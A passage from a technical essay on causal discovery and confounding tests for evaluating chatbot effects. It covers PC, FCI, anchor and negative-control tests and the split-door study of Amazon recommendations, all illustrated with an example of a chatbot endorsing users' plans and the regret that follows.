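- If X → Z, commitment is a mediator, and there is nothing to adjust for. The effect is the raw difference, 25% − 12.7% = 12.3 points.

IDA returns both numbers. If PC's assumptions hold and its tests were right, one is the true effect, so the evaluator can report that endorsement raises regret by at least 5 points. Their average has no particular meaning, because neither graph implies it.

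IDA can estimate effects without listing every graph in an equivalence class, which can contain millions. The direct causes of the treatment X are always a valid adjustment set, so IDA only has to consider which of the variables with an undirected link to X could also be direct causes. With three such links, there are at most eight possibilities.

Some missing arrow directions don't affect the estimate. Perković and colleagues proved the generalised adjustment criterion, which extends the complete adjustment criterion to partly oriented graphs. It also requires every path from X to Y that might be causal to begin with an arrow that definitely points out of X. In the debt example, X – Z → Y might be causal but begins with an undirected link, so no single adjustment set is valid for both graphs. If there were no arrow from commitment (Z) to regret (Y), the requirement would hold, and both graphs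 would give the same estimate.

### What changes when confounders may be hidden

It is hard to believe that chat logs contain every confounder, yet most algorithms assume something like this. Yi, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios*, compared 12 mainstream algorithms, including PC, and none of them allows for hidden confounders. FCI (fast causal inference), which Spirtes and colleagues developed in the 1990s, does. It begins like PC, but runs additional tests and draws weaker conclusions from them. Its output has a separate mark at each end of a link, and Maathuis and Colombo (2015), in *A Generalized Back-Door Criterion*, explain how to read them:

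| Link | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A → B | A affects B, perhaps through other variables, and B does not affect A |
| A ↔ B | Neither affects the other, so they share a hidden cause |
| A o→ B | B does not affect A, but the tests cannot tell whether A affects B |
| A o–o B | The tests cannot tell whether either affects the other |

When the data include the version, FCI returns V o→ X ←o Z, X → Y and Z → Y. The circles mean that commitment may affect endorsement or may only share a hidden cause with it.

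An arrow X → Y rules out a hidden confounder of X and Y only if the arrow is what Maathuis and Colombo call visible. In the simplest case, this requires a third variable with an arrowhead pointing into X and no link to Y, which the version satisfies here. As in the argument for R1, a hidden confounder of endorsement and regret would have shown up in the tests, so FCI would have kept a link between version and regret. Maathuis and Colombo's generalised backdoor criterion counts any path as a backdoor path unless it begins with a visible arrow out of X. {Commitment} blocks all backdoor paths here, so the estimate is again 5 points.

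When debt replaces the version, FCI returns X o→ Y. Hidden distress could then explain the entire association between endorsement and regret, so the effect might be zero, and no adjustment set is valid for every graph consistent with the test results. PC's lower bound of 5 points depended entirely on assuming that there was no such confounder.

### When the whole graph is worth learning

If the evaluator wants to estimate one effect and knows that every covariate is pretreatment, learning the whole graph can't reveal more about whether that effect exists than R1 and R2 do, because those rules are complete. The graph is more useful to an evaluator who wants to estimate several effects, such as those of endorsements, warnings and lists of next steps on regret and complaints. It can also help distinguish mediators from confounders when the timing is unclear, and find the adjustment set that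 gives the most precise estimate.

The number of tests depends on how densely the variables are linked. Franquesa Monés, Zhang and Uhler (2026), in *On the Number of Conditional Independence Tests in Constraint-based Causal Discovery*, explain that in the worst case the number of tests PC runs grows exponentially with the number of links that the most connected variable has. If a variable has 15 links, there are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible sets of control variables for each link. Their own algorithm can need far fewer tests, but they prove that if the graph contains s variables that all have undirected links to each other, any constraint-based method needs at least 2ˢ − s − 1 tests to confirm the equivalence class. For ten such variables, that is 1,013 tests.

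Knowing the causal order makes the problem much easier, and timestamps may supply much of that order. One test per pair of variables is then enough, or 435 tests for 30 variables. However, each test has to control for every other variable that precedes the later one in the pair, and there can be up to 28 of these.

### How one missed dependence reverses an arrow

PC uses each test result to decide which tests to run next and which way the arrows point, so one wrong result can lead to more errors. *How PC-based Methods Err* (Faltenbacher, Wahl and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a chain of three variables with weak effects. If PC misses the faint association between the two ends, it mistakes the chain for a collider.

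The same thing can happen in the version example. Regret is 19% under the newer version and 17.5% under the older one, and PC first tests this pair without control variables. With 10,000 conversations, the expected z-score is about 1.9, so a test at the 5% level misses the difference in about half of all samples. When it does, PC deletes the V–Y edge and records an empty set of controls for the pair. In step 4, it then marks endorsement as a collider between version and regret, and draws an arrow from regret to endorsement. In the resulting graph, endorsement has no effect on regret, although the true effect is 5 points. With 40,000 conversations, the first test would miss the difference only about 3% of the time.

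Timestamps would expose this error, since regret comes after the reply. Under R2, the same missed difference would imply that endorsement has no effect, and the timestamps would not contradict that. Errors among variables with no clear time order are harder to notice. Faltenbacher and colleagues propose a coherency score, the share of PC's test results that agree with the graph it returned. A score below 1 means that a test was wrong or an assumption failed. On a standard dataset about cars, PC's graph showed no obvious conflicts but scored 0.917. A score of 1 is less informative. The wrong graph in the version example would score 1, because PC never tests version and regret again after deleting their link.

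Conservative PC, a variant by Ramsey and colleagues, does test such pairs again. It would find version and regret independent without controls, and also independent given endorsement and commitment. These results conflict on whether endorsement is a collider, so conservative PC would mark the directions as ambiguous. FCI doesn't avoid the problem because, as *CauTion* (2026) notes, it inherits PC's sensitivity to wrong test results.

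Jahn, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery with False Positive Error Control*, developed conservative PC into a method with a guarantee about false links. It first links variables that are dependent given all the others. It then tests each pair while controlling for sets of nearby variables, with a correction for the number of pairs, and marks any direction as ambiguous if the results conflict. The expected share of false links is at most

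(Δ + 1) × α + p,

where Δ is the largest number of links any variable has in the true graph, α is the significance level, and p is the probability that the first step misses a link it should contain. If Δ is 4, α is 0.01 and p is 0.02, the limit is 7%. A wrongly directed link can count as false too. However, an output with ambiguous directions allows several graphs, and the guarantee applies only to the one with the fewest errors.

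The method requires a much weaker form of faithfulness than PC does, but it assumes linear relationships, normally distributed noise and no hidden confounders, and yes/no data on endorsement and regret don't fit these assumptions. Jahn and colleagues tested it on 10,000 measurements of 11 variables from a light tunnel, an apparatus with a light source, polarising filters and sensors. The tunnel's causal graph is known because engineers built the apparatus. The method's overall balance between finding true links and avoiding false ones was competitive with that of PC and other standard methods. But it left the directions of many links ambiguous, which limits its use for choosing an adjustment set. Experiments on two of the variables would have resolved most of these directions.

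### Evidence from real data

Researchers mostly test these algorithms on simulated data, where they know the true graph. *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (2026) warns that the results depend on hidden features of the simulations. In many simulations, for example, variance tends to increase along the causal order, so an algorithm can find the order by sorting the variables by variance. In *CausalArena*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared methods on three kinds of simulated system and on tables of real data, and the methods' rankings changed substantially from one to another.

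PC's scores also vary widely. F1, a common measure, combines the share of proposed links that are true with the share of true links found, and equals 1 for a perfect graph. PC's average F1 was 0.449 in *FoundCause* (2026), on 14 benchmark datasets, some of them simulated, and 0.18 in *TabCausal* (2026), on 13 real datasets. Both papers propose rival methods, so their authors had little reason to make PC perform as well as it could. *FoundCause* also tested GRaSP, the best of the older algorithms in its comparison, on the light tunnel. GRaSP found 20 of the 39 true links and added up to nine false ones.

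An apparatus in a laboratory is a fairly easy case, because researchers can vary each part as often as they like. Company records are closer to what an AI evaluator has. Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data*, followed 2,901 US firms over 31 quarters. They recorded 71 types of corporate action and 11 items from the firms' financial statements, and annotators judged which actions directly affect which items. A good method should give higher scores to the 222 direct pairs than to the 429 others. Jonnalagedda and colleagues measured how often it did so, where 0.5 is chance:

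| Method | Comparing items for the same action | Comparing actions for the same item |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise cross-correlation | 0.824 | 0.643 |
| Best discovery method | 0.700 | 0.579 |
| PCMCI+, a version of PC for time series | 0.650 | 0.548 |

Cross-correlation only measures how strongly an action correlates with later values of an item, and does not separate direct effects from confounding. No discovery method beat it, even though the researchers chose each method's settings using the correct answers. The scores in the first column overstate how much any method learned from the data, because counting how often the annotators said that other actions affect an item gives 0.860 without using any financial data. In the second column, which removes this advantage, the gap between cross-correlation and the best discovery method is within the margin of error.

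Many effects were too small to detect. An action had to occur about 752 times for a simple comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation, and 40 of the 71 actions occurred less often than that. An evaluator studying a chatbot would similarly need about 800 conversations containing the behaviour to have the same chance of detecting an increase in regret from 18% to 22%, even with unlimited conversations for comparison.

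Rarity was one of several obstacles. In a separate test on part of the data, Jonnalagedda and colleagues supplied the control variables that the expert graph implied, so no algorithm had to find them. This should have removed the associations for pairs without a direct effect, but most remained, and the score fell from 0.647 to 0.533. The expert graph may omit some causes, or there may be hidden confounders. Actions also tended to happen together. The typical action occurred in the same quarter as another action 89% of the time, which makes their effects hard to separate.

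These results don't rule out using PC and FCI on such data. The annotators judged whether an accounting mechanism exists without running experiments, and they agreed unanimously on only 95 of the 222 direct pairs. The versions of PC and FCI were also too slow to tune fully, so they ran with at most two control variables. But an evaluator with a large set of logs would face the same limits on computing time.

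### Graphs proposed by language models

A language model can propose a graph from the names and descriptions of the variables, without any data. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues, 2025) reports an F1 of 0.93 for this approach on Asia, a small graph about lung disease that researchers have used since the 1980s. The same approach scored 0.54 on a graph about Alzheimer's disease that experts published after the model's training data ended. Memorisation probably explains much of the difference, since GPT-4 could reproduce every link in Asia from the dataset's name and a list of its variables. The Alzheimer's graph may also be harder, because the five experts who drew it disagreed substantially. Memorisation doesn't explain every good result, though. *DMCD* (2026), which combines a language model with statistical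 tests, probed its model for knowledge of the benchmarks and found no sign of it.

Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026), in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, asked 12 open-weight models whether one variable directly causes another, for every pair in six published graphs. The models wrongly answered yes for 40.0% of pairs with only an indirect effect, 36.0% of pairs where the effect runs the other way, and 28.2% of other pairs without a direct effect. In more than four-fifths of the first two kinds of mistake, the models stated a confidence of at least 80%. On the largest graph, with 186 variables, fewer than 2% of the links they proposed were in the published graph.

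A reversed arrow is a worse error for choosing an adjustment set than an indirect effect drawn as a direct one. An extra arrow that respects the causal order may add an unnecessary control variable, but a reversed arrow can make a mediator look like a confounder.

Kumar and colleagues tested models with at most 72 billion parameters, and much stronger models now exist. Even these may do worse as graphs grow. In *CausaLab* (2026), GPT-5.2 could both observe simulated systems and experiment on them. It recovered three-variable graphs perfectly but did worse on graphs with six or seven.

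Combining a language model with data seems more promising than using either alone. When Srivastava and colleagues gave PC the model's graph as a starting point, F1 on the Alzheimer's graph rose from 0.54 to 0.67. In *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model-Averaging for Causal Discovery*, Tench and Demeester (2026) run eight algorithms and consult an expert only about links on which the algorithms disagree. The expert may be a person or a language model, but in their experiments it was a simulation that gave the right answer at a fixed rate. Their method had a significantly better F1 than a version of PC in 18 of 26 settings with clean data.

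An evaluator could likewise ask a language model about the direction of the link between commitment and endorsement, the only one PC left undirected. The estimate is either 5 points or 12.3, depending on the direction, which the variable names alone don't determine. The direction depends on which messages the company used to calculate the commitment score, so the evaluator should ask the engineers.

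## Testing whether a chosen adjustment is sufficient

An evaluator may control for commitment because an expert drew a graph, an algorithm selected it, or earlier studies did so. In each case it would help to check that no hidden confounder remains. Huber and Kueck (2022) proved that observational data can sometimes show whether an adjustment is sufficient, although many statisticians hold that it cannot. Pearl wrote in 2009 that "confounding bias cannot be detected or corrected by statistical methods alone". According to Guo and colleagues, an analyst who knows nothing about the causal structure has to assume that some set of covariates is sufficient, since observational data alone cannot test this.

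### Why both sides are right

The 10,000 conversations illustrate the argument that the data can't be used to test whether an adjustment is sufficient. Among uncommitted users, 15% regretted their decision after endorsement and 10% after a neutral reply. If controlling for commitment is sufficient, 10% of the users who received endorsement would have regretted their decision after a neutral reply. If hidden distress explains the whole gap, 15% would have. The logs would contain the same numbers in both cases, because these users never received a neutral reply.

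Huber and Kueck add an anchor variable to the data. They make the same assumptions as rule R1 about time order and faithfulness, and also require the anchor to be related to the treatment among units with the same values of the controls. The data can confirm that relation but not the other assumptions, which concern causes. This is consistent with Pearl, who says that an analyst needs some causal assumption and counts faithfulness as one. In *Simpson's Paradox, Confounding, and Collapsibility* (2013), Pearl describes tests that can warn of bias, but maintains that statistical criteria can't generally replace the causal definition of confounding. It is also consistent with Guo and colleagues, who describe an analyst with no structural knowledge, whereas an evaluator with timestamps has some.

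Robins and Wasserman raise an objection that is harder to answer because they accept the faithfulness assumption. In *The Impossibility of Inferring Causation from Association Without Background Knowledge*, they argue that there are so many potential confounders that at least one very likely affects both treatment and outcome. They prove that if the probability of no hidden confounder is small relative to the sample size, the data alone can't identify causal relationships.

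For example, suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 1% chance that nothing confounds endorsement and regret once commitment is controlled for. A test correctly passes 95% of unconfounded cases, but also passes 20% of confounded ones. After a pass, the probability of no hidden confounder is

0.01 × 0.95 / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.20) ≈ 4.6%.

The evaluator should therefore still expect some confounding, but evaluators rarely need to know that there is none. A confounder that changes the estimate from 5 points to 4.8 would not affect the company's decision. It is more useful to know whether the remaining confounding could be large, and a sensitive test can provide evidence about that. Robins and Wasserman's conclusion is strongest for small effects, which they say observational studies can never reliably establish or rule out.

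### The Huber–Kueck test

The test checks whether V and Y are independent given Z and X, which is also the second condition of rule R1. Huber and Kueck proved that, under their assumptions, this independence holds if and only if both of the following are true:

- Given Z, the treatment is independent of the potential outcomes, so adjusting for Z is sufficient.
- Given Z, the anchor is independent of the potential outcomes, so it affects the outcome only through the treatment and shares no hidden cause with it.

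With the model version as the anchor, the test compares users with the same commitment who received the same kind of reply. As with R1, regret could still differ between versions either because the newer one does something else that causes regret or because hidden distress affects both endorsement and regret. If regret doesn't differ, faithfulness rules out both problems. If it does, the test doesn't show which problem caused the difference, so it has to check for both at once.

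An anchor that meets the second condition is a valid instrument, and economists often use instruments to estimate effects directly. In the chatbot example, the newer version raises regret by 1.5 points and endorsement by 30 points, so the instrumental estimate is 1.5 / 0.3 = 5 points. In general, such an estimate requires a further assumption and applies only to users whose replies the version changed. Here it is also less precise than adjustment, with a standard error of about 2.4 points compared with 0.9. Huber and Kueck use the anchor only for the test. If the adjustment passes, the evaluator estimates the effect by controlling for Z, which gives the average for the whole population.

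For an anchor with two values, the hypothesis is that

E[Y | V = 1, X = x, Z = z] − E[Y | V = 0, X = x, Z = z] = 0

for every x and z. Equal averages are enough if the evaluator only wants an average effect. With commitment as the only control, there are four comparisons to make. With 50 controls there are far too many, so Huber and Kueck use machine learning to predict the outcome with each value of the anchor.

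The first test estimates the average difference across everyone, using the doubly robust formula with the anchor in the treatment's place and the treatment among the controls. This test can miss differences that cancel. If the newer version raised regret by 3 points among committed users and lowered it by 2 among the others, with replies held fixed, the average would be 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 2 = 0. The second test therefore averages the squared differences, which can't cancel. The analyst must add random noise to this statistic, because it would otherwise have no usable distribution when the hypothesis is true, but too much noise can hide a real violation.

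#### The simulations

Huber and Kueck tried both tests on simulated data with 50 covariates, using 1,000 simulations for each setting. At the significance level they chose, a test should reject a sound adjustment with a valid anchor 10% of the time. The table gives the percentage of simulations in which each test rejected:

| | Average, n = 1,000 | Average, n = 4,000 | Squared, n = 1,000 | Squared, n = 4,000 |
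|---|---|---|---|---|
| No violation | 15.1 | 13.5 | 9.7 | 9.1 |
| Hidden confounder | 65.7 | 97.9 | 99.2 | 100 |
| Anchor affects outcome directly | 100 | 100 | 18.6 | 100 |
| Hidden confounder, violations cancel on average | 13.9 | 18.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Direct effect of anchor, violations cancel on average | 14.3 | 12.0 | 67.8 | 99.5 |

The average test is nearly useless when violations cancel out, because it rejects about as often as when there are none. The squared test is better overall but can miss a small direct effect of the anchor in a sample of 1,000. Huber and Kueck also tried a compromise that uses half the data to find subgroups where violations seem largest and the other half to test those subgroups. It needed about 12,000 observations to detect a hidden confounder reliably, and it rejected sound adjustments in 15% to 25% of simulations.

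These detection rates are probably too optimistic for chat logs. In the first set of simulations, a one-standard-deviation change in the hidden confounder shifted the outcome by half the treatment effect, and by five times the standard deviation of the random noise. Regret is much noisier, because it is a yes/no variable with a standard deviation of about 39 percentage points and the effect is only 5 points.

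The test is also less likely to detect confounding when the anchor has little effect on the treatment. In a linear model with a valid anchor, the difference to be detected is roughly the confounding bias multiplied by the anchor's effect on the treatment. If hidden distress biased the estimate by 5 points, regret would differ between versions by only about 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 points, with commitment and the type of reply held fixed. A test on 10,000 conversations would often miss a difference this small.

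Huber and Kueck suggest reversing the hypotheses in such cases. The evaluator chooses the largest violation they would tolerate, and the adjustment passes only if the data show that the actual violation is smaller. A small sample then makes it harder to pass.

#### Children and mothers' work

Huber and Kueck applied their tests to 1980 US census data that Angrist and Evans had used to study how children affect mothers' employment. The treatment was having at least three children, and the outcome was how many weeks the mother worked in a year. The anchor was whether the first two children were the same sex. This is practically random, and parents who want both a son and a daughter are more likely to have a third child if the first two are the same sex.

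The sample contained 143,410 married white couples in which the mother had 12 years of education. Huber and Kueck controlled for both parents' ages, the mother's age at her first birth and the father's income. Both tests rejected at the 5% level. With the controls and the number of children held fixed, mothers whose first two children were the same sex worked an estimated 0.22 weeks more, with a standard error of 0.11. The squared test rejected much more strongly, with a p-value close to zero.

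Even a difference of about a day and a half (0.22 weeks) could indicate a large bias, because the sex of the first two children only modestly affects whether parents have a third. If it changed that probability by 6 percentage points, for example, and confounding were the only problem, the estimated effect of a third child would be wrong by about 0.22 / 0.06 = 3.7 weeks.

Huber and Kueck think confounding is the most likely explanation, since they had so few controls. A woman's career plans, for instance, could affect both how many children she has and how much she works. But they can't rule out a problem with the anchor. Two children of the same sex may be cheaper to raise, perhaps because they can share clothes, and this could affect the mother's work even if she has no third child.

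### When a model version fails the test

A model version is more likely than the sex of two children to affect the outcome in several ways. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that updates during a trial can change the treatment itself. The newer version may endorse plans more warmly, so that "endorsement" means something different under each version. It may also write longer lists of next steps or give fewer warnings. So if {commitment} fails the test, the evaluator can't conclude that users differ in some hidden way, such as distress.

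The direction of the difference can hint at its cause. Suppose distress makes both endorsement and regret more likely. Because the older version endorses fewer plans, distressed users make up a larger share of both those it endorses and those it answers neutrally. Among users with the same commitment and kind of reply, hidden distress would therefore make regret lower under the newer version. If regret is instead 2 points higher, a more likely explanation is that the newer version does something else that causes regret. If regret is 2 points lower, the cause could be distress, but it could also be better warnings from the newer version. The test would also pass despite a wrong adjusted estimate if distress lowered regret by 2 points and longer lists raised it by 2.

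The evaluator can then add the version to the controls and use a narrower anchor, such as the filter that blocks endorsements at random. If {commitment, version} passes this test, that is evidence that the earlier rejection came from the version's other behaviours. If it fails in the direction that distress would produce, hidden confounding becomes more plausible. An engineer's list of what changed between versions would help interpret either result.

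### Learning the anchor from data

The Huber–Kueck test requires the evaluator to name the anchor in advance. Apfel, Hatamyar and colleagues (2024), in *Learning control variables and instruments for causal analysis in observational data*, a paper that Huber and Kueck co-wrote, extended the test to choose one from the data. The procedure has three steps:

1. Find every pretreatment variable that is strongly associated with the treatment, given all the others.
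2. Treat each of these variables in turn as the anchor, control for all the remaining pretreatment variables, and test whether the anchor is independent of the outcome given the treatment and the controls.
3. If any candidate passes, conclude that the adjustment is sufficient. If several pass, use the one with the highest p-value.

The extension also has a new test statistic that doesn't need artificial noise. It always controls for every variable except the anchor, so 10 variables require at most 10 tests, instead of the 5,120 combinations in an exhaustive search for R1. If one of the controlled variables is a collider, like the reminders in the M-shaped graph, every candidate may fail even though a smaller adjustment set would be valid.

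Apfel and colleagues reverse the usual roles of the hypotheses. Their null hypothesis is that the procedure cannot identify the effect, and they prove that the probability of wrongly rejecting it approaches zero as the sample grows. The guarantee doesn't cover small samples, where an anchor can pass because the test misses a dependence. They tested the method on samples of 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 with ten covariates, and caution that it may need a large sample.

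Apfel and colleagues' real example is the Oregon Health Insurance Experiment, in which a lottery allowed some low-income adults to apply for Medicaid, a public insurance programme. Winning the lottery was random, but enrolling in Medicaid was not. In a sample of 23,762 people, they wanted to know whether 218 characteristics recorded before the lottery were sufficient to adjust for the differences between people who enrolled and people who didn't.

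The procedure selected the lottery as the anchor. For visits to a primary-care doctor, the p-values from three machine-learning methods were 0.997, 0.999 and 0.735, so there was no sign of a violation. For the number of prescriptions, they were 0.148, 0.472 and 0.407. Apfel and colleagues required a p-value above 0.3 in this application, so the prescription result was less conclusive because one of its p-values fell below that threshold.

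The procedure reassuringly found the variable a researcher would have chosen, but it dropped the other candidates for lack of overlap, not for being related to the outcome. Too many people had characteristics that almost determined the candidate's value, leaving nobody comparable with a different value. The example therefore provides little evidence that the method can distinguish a good anchor from a bad one when both have enough overlap.

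### Outcomes that the treatment cannot affect

An evaluator without an anchor can instead look for a negative-control outcome, which the treatment cannot affect but which shares hidden confounders with the real outcome. If the treatment is still associated with the negative control after adjustment, the association must come from something other than a causal effect.

*A confounding bridge approach for double negative control inference on causal effects* (2018) gives two examples from epidemiology. One study found that deaths from heart disease increased after acute stress but cancer deaths did not, which made it more plausible that stress had caused the heart deaths. Another found slightly more diarrhoea where water contained more *E. coli*. Respiratory symptoms showed a similar increase, so confounding probably explained at least part of the association with diarrhoea.

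Timing can also provide a negative control. *Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness* describes a study of older people in which those vaccinated against influenza went to hospital less often during the flu season. The association was practically the same before the season began, when the vaccine could have prevented very little influenza, so healthier people were presumably more likely to get vaccinated.

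For the chatbot, the evaluator could use regret about a decision the user made before the conversation. Suppose that, among equally committed users, those who received endorsement were 3 points more likely to regret such a decision. Distress might explain this, since it could affect both earlier decisions and the present one. The evaluator can't just subtract 3 points from the estimated effect of 5, because distress may not affect both decisions equally. If it affects the present decision twice as strongly, the bias would be 6 points, more than the whole estimate. Correcting the estimate requires further assumptions and usually more control variables.

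The evaluator has to ask the question about earlier decisions before the reply. If the evaluator asks on day 30, a user who resigned after endorsement and now feels miserable may have come to regret earlier decisions too. The treatment would then affect the answer, so it would no longer be a valid negative control.

An association with the negative control doesn't always mean confounding. *Negative controls* lists collider bias, measurement error and missing data as alternatives, and warns that opposing biases can also cancel out and give a reassuring result near zero. *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes* discusses differences in how thoroughly researchers detect the outcome. For example, if users who received endorsement talk to the chatbot more often, the logs may record more of their regrets of every kind.

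Choosing a negative control therefore requires causal judgement, as choosing an anchor does. *Negative controls and how to use them* advises researchers to list the common causes of treatment and outcome, decide which unmeasured ones the control should detect, and state the expected direction of the bias in advance. For example, regret about an earlier purchase may be a good control for detecting confounding by distress but a poor one for detecting confounding by whether the user hates their job.

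A negative-control *exposure* has no direct effect on the outcome but shares confounders with the treatment, much like an anchor. *Tuning LASSO Models for Propensity Score Weighting* explains that the analyst must also control for the treatment when testing one, because an exposure that influences the treatment will otherwise be associated with the outcome through it. The analyst can instead run the test only on untreated people. For example, an evaluator could compare regret between model versions among users who all received neutral replies, which avoids assumptions about how endorsement affects different users.

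Negative controls can also expose problems in experiments on simulated people. An auditor who has no data on real users might ask a language model to play a user, show it either an endorsement or a neutral reply, and ask whether it regrets its decision. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) points out that changing the reply may also change the simulated user's unstated characteristics. For example, the simulated users who see the endorsement may be richer or more impulsive, which confounds the comparison even though the auditor assigned the replies.

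The paper's remedy is to ask the simulated users about stable traits that the reply shouldn't affect, and to compare the answers using the total variation distance,

½ Σ_w |P(w | endorsement) − P(w | neutral reply)|,

where w runs over the possible answers. If 60% of simulated users report having savings after endorsement and 45% do after a neutral reply, the distance is 0.15. It would be zero if the two groups gave the same distribution of answers. A small distance is reassuring only if the chosen traits are sensitive to the hidden changes that matter.

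### The split-door criterion and Amazon's recommendations

Researchers usually use a negative-control outcome to judge an entire study, but Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2016), in *Split-Door Criterion*, used one to search a large dataset for the parts where confounding seemed to be absent. They wanted to know how many visits Amazon's recommender system caused to its product pages. Their data are from September 2013 to May 2014, so the numbers describe an old version of the system, but the study is still an instructive audit by outsiders.

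Suppose a customer looks at Jonathan Franzen's novel *Purity* and clicks on a recommendation for his earlier novel *Freedom*. This visit counts as a success in the recommender's click-through rate, even though a Franzen fan might have searched for *Freedom* anyway. Interest in Franzen is a hidden confounder that increases visits to both pages.

Amazon's web addresses recorded whether a visitor had arrived through a recommendation, so the researchers could split visits to the recommended product into two parts:

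- X is the number of visits to the first product's page each day.
- Y_R is the number of referred visits to the second product, through the recommendation on the first product's page.
- Y_D is the number of direct visits to the second product, through search or any other route.

If interest in Franzen drives visits to both books, X and Y_D should rise and fall together. If X and Y_D are independent, Sharma, Hofman and Watts conclude that X and Y_R are unconfounded during that period. Then P(Y_R | do(X)) = P(Y_R | X), so they can estimate the recommender's effect directly from the observed clicks.

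This requires faithfulness and an assumption they call connectedness, that every hidden confounder of X and Y_R also affects Y_D. With linear relationships, let U be hidden demand, γ₁ its effect on X and γ₃ its effect on Y_D. Then

Cov(X, Y_D) = γ₁ γ₃ Var(U).

Connectedness means that γ₃ isn't zero. If the covariance is zero, either demand doesn't affect X or demand was constant during the period, so demand can't confound the estimate. The criterion also assumes that visits to the first product don't cause direct visits to the second.

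Connectedness is fairly plausible here because anyone who wants a book can search for it. The assumption would fail if some customers already interested in *Freedom* reached the book only through the recommendation. The researchers argue that even a few direct visits from such customers would satisfy it. This is true with unlimited data, but so few visits may be impossible to detect in a short period.

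#### Fifteen days at a time

The data covered 23.4 million page visits to 1.3 million products by 2.1 million users who had installed the Bing Toolbar and agreed to share their browsing. The researchers studied about 22,000 products that received at least 10 visits on at least one day, together with the products that Amazon recommended under "Customers who bought this also bought".

They divided the nine months into 15-day windows. A longer window would have made the independence test more reliable, but Amazon would have been more likely to change its recommendations within it. Each pair of products in a window was a candidate, for a total of over 114,000.

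For each candidate, they measured how closely daily visits to the first product were related to direct visits to the second. They then replaced the first series many times with random draws from the overall data. The p-value was the share of these random series that were at least as closely related to direct visits as the real one.

Researchers normally look for a small p-value, which is evidence against independence. Sharma, Hofman and Watts wanted evidence for independence, so they accepted a candidate only if its p-value was above 0.95. A threshold of 0.05 would have let in many pairs whose dependence the test had failed to detect in 15 days of data. The stricter threshold also discards about 95% of the sound candidates, because p-values are evenly spread between 0 and 1 when two series are independent. The researchers had so many candidates that more than 7,000 still remained.

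#### How many clicks the recommender caused

In the accepted windows, the estimated causal click-through rate was 2.6%, with error bars from 2.0% to 2.7%. The raw rate across all pairs was 9.6%. The researchers concluded that nearly 75% of the visits through recommendations would probably have happened without them. The raw rate ranged from 5% for personal computers to 14% for e-books, while the causal estimate was below 5% in every product category. Depending on the category, the raw rate was two to five times the causal estimate.

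Some of the accepted windows must be unsound. Sharma, Hofman and Watts estimated that 18.7% of all candidates were dependent, and derived an upper limit on the expected share of dependent pairs among those accepted:

(1 − α) × 0.187 × 114,469 / number accepted,

where α is the p-value threshold. Lowering α to 0.80 increased the number accepted to over 20,000, but gave a limit of 0.21, so about one in five accepted windows might be invalid. At 0.95 the same formula still gives about 0.15. The stricter threshold helps only a little because it discards sound windows almost as quickly as the formula assumes it discards unsound ones. The reported error bars allow for these mistakes, which is why they extend further below 2.6% than above it.

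This calculation covers errors in the independence test, but not failures of connectedness. To see how much such failures could matter, the researchers added an artificial confounder to visits to the first product and to referred visits, but not to direct visits. For a linear model with standardised variables, they showed that the bias is

κ × c₁ × c₂,

where c₁ and c₂ are the confounder's effects on X and Y_R, and κ is the share of accepted windows that it affects. The bias is therefore large only if both effects are strong, and it halves if half the windows are unaffected. The simulations on the Amazon data followed a similar pattern. They measure the consequences of a violation but can't show whether one occurred.

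#### Which products the estimate describes

The accepted windows covered over 5,000 of the 22,000 products studied, nearly a quarter. These products were spread across categories in almost the same proportions as the full set, although e-books received a disproportionate share of the visits. An earlier method that used only sudden surges in traffic had found usable windows for 4,000 products in the same data. The split-door criterion can also use ordinary fluctuations, as long as the two products' fluctuations are unrelated.

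Sharma, Hofman and Watts acknowledge that a similar mix of categories doesn't make the accepted pairs representative. Their causal estimate for an accepted window is the click-through rate observed in that window, so the study compares the rate in accepted windows (2.6%) with the rate in all windows (9.6%). Requiring independent demand may favour pairs of products that have less in common, and customers may be less interested in recommendations for unrelated products. If so, some of the gap reflects a smaller effect in the accepted pairs rather than confounding in the others. The claim that 75% of clicks would have happened anyway depends on the effect being similar in both groups, which the data don't establish.

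Companies with full access to their logs can face the same confounding. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (Merkov, Rohde and colleagues, 2025) explains that a recommender's decisions depend on recorded features, so its owner should in principle be able to control for all of them. In practice, engineers simplify features or divide the system into modules that use different ones. If the model estimating the effect omits a feature that influenced the recommendation, that feature can become a hidden confounder even though the company recorded it.

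An evaluator could apply the split-door criterion to a shopping chatbot, with purchases through the chatbot's links as Y_R and other purchases of the same product as Y_D. The criterion suits the regret example less well. There, the two parts of the outcome would be regret about a plan that the chatbot endorsed and regret about the user's other plans, which can have different causes. A bad job market makes people regret resigning without making them regret a loan to a friend, so a test on regret about other plans could miss a confounder that affects regret about the endorsed plan.

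## How independence tests mislead in finite samples

Most of the methods described so far accept an adjustment set when a test fails to find a dependence. A significance test alone doesn't justify that step. Rejecting independence at the 5% level means the data would have been surprising if the variables were independent, but failing to reject it may only mean that the sample is too small to reveal a dependence. In most research, missing a dependence means missing a discovery, but here it may lead an evaluator to report a confounded estimate as a causal effect.

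### A confounder the test usually misses

Leave commitment aside for now, and suppose that distress (U) is the only confounder and the logs don't record it. Half the users are distressed. The company assigns the model version (V) by a fair coin flip, with V = 1 for the newer version, and

P(X = 1) = 0.2 + 0.3V + 0.3U

P(Y = 1) = 0.1 + 0.05X + 0.2U.

Endorsement (X) therefore raises regret (Y) by 5 percentage points. But 65% of users who received endorsement are distressed, compared with 35% of the others, so the observed gap is 5 + 0.3 × 20 = 11 points. No logged variable blocks the path through distress, so no valid adjustment set exists.

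The version is a very good anchor, since it strongly affects endorsement and has no other connection with regret. With unlimited data, it would expose the problem:

| | Distressed, newer version | Distressed, older version | Regret, newer version | Regret, older version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | 61.5% | 71.4% | 27.3% | 29.3% |
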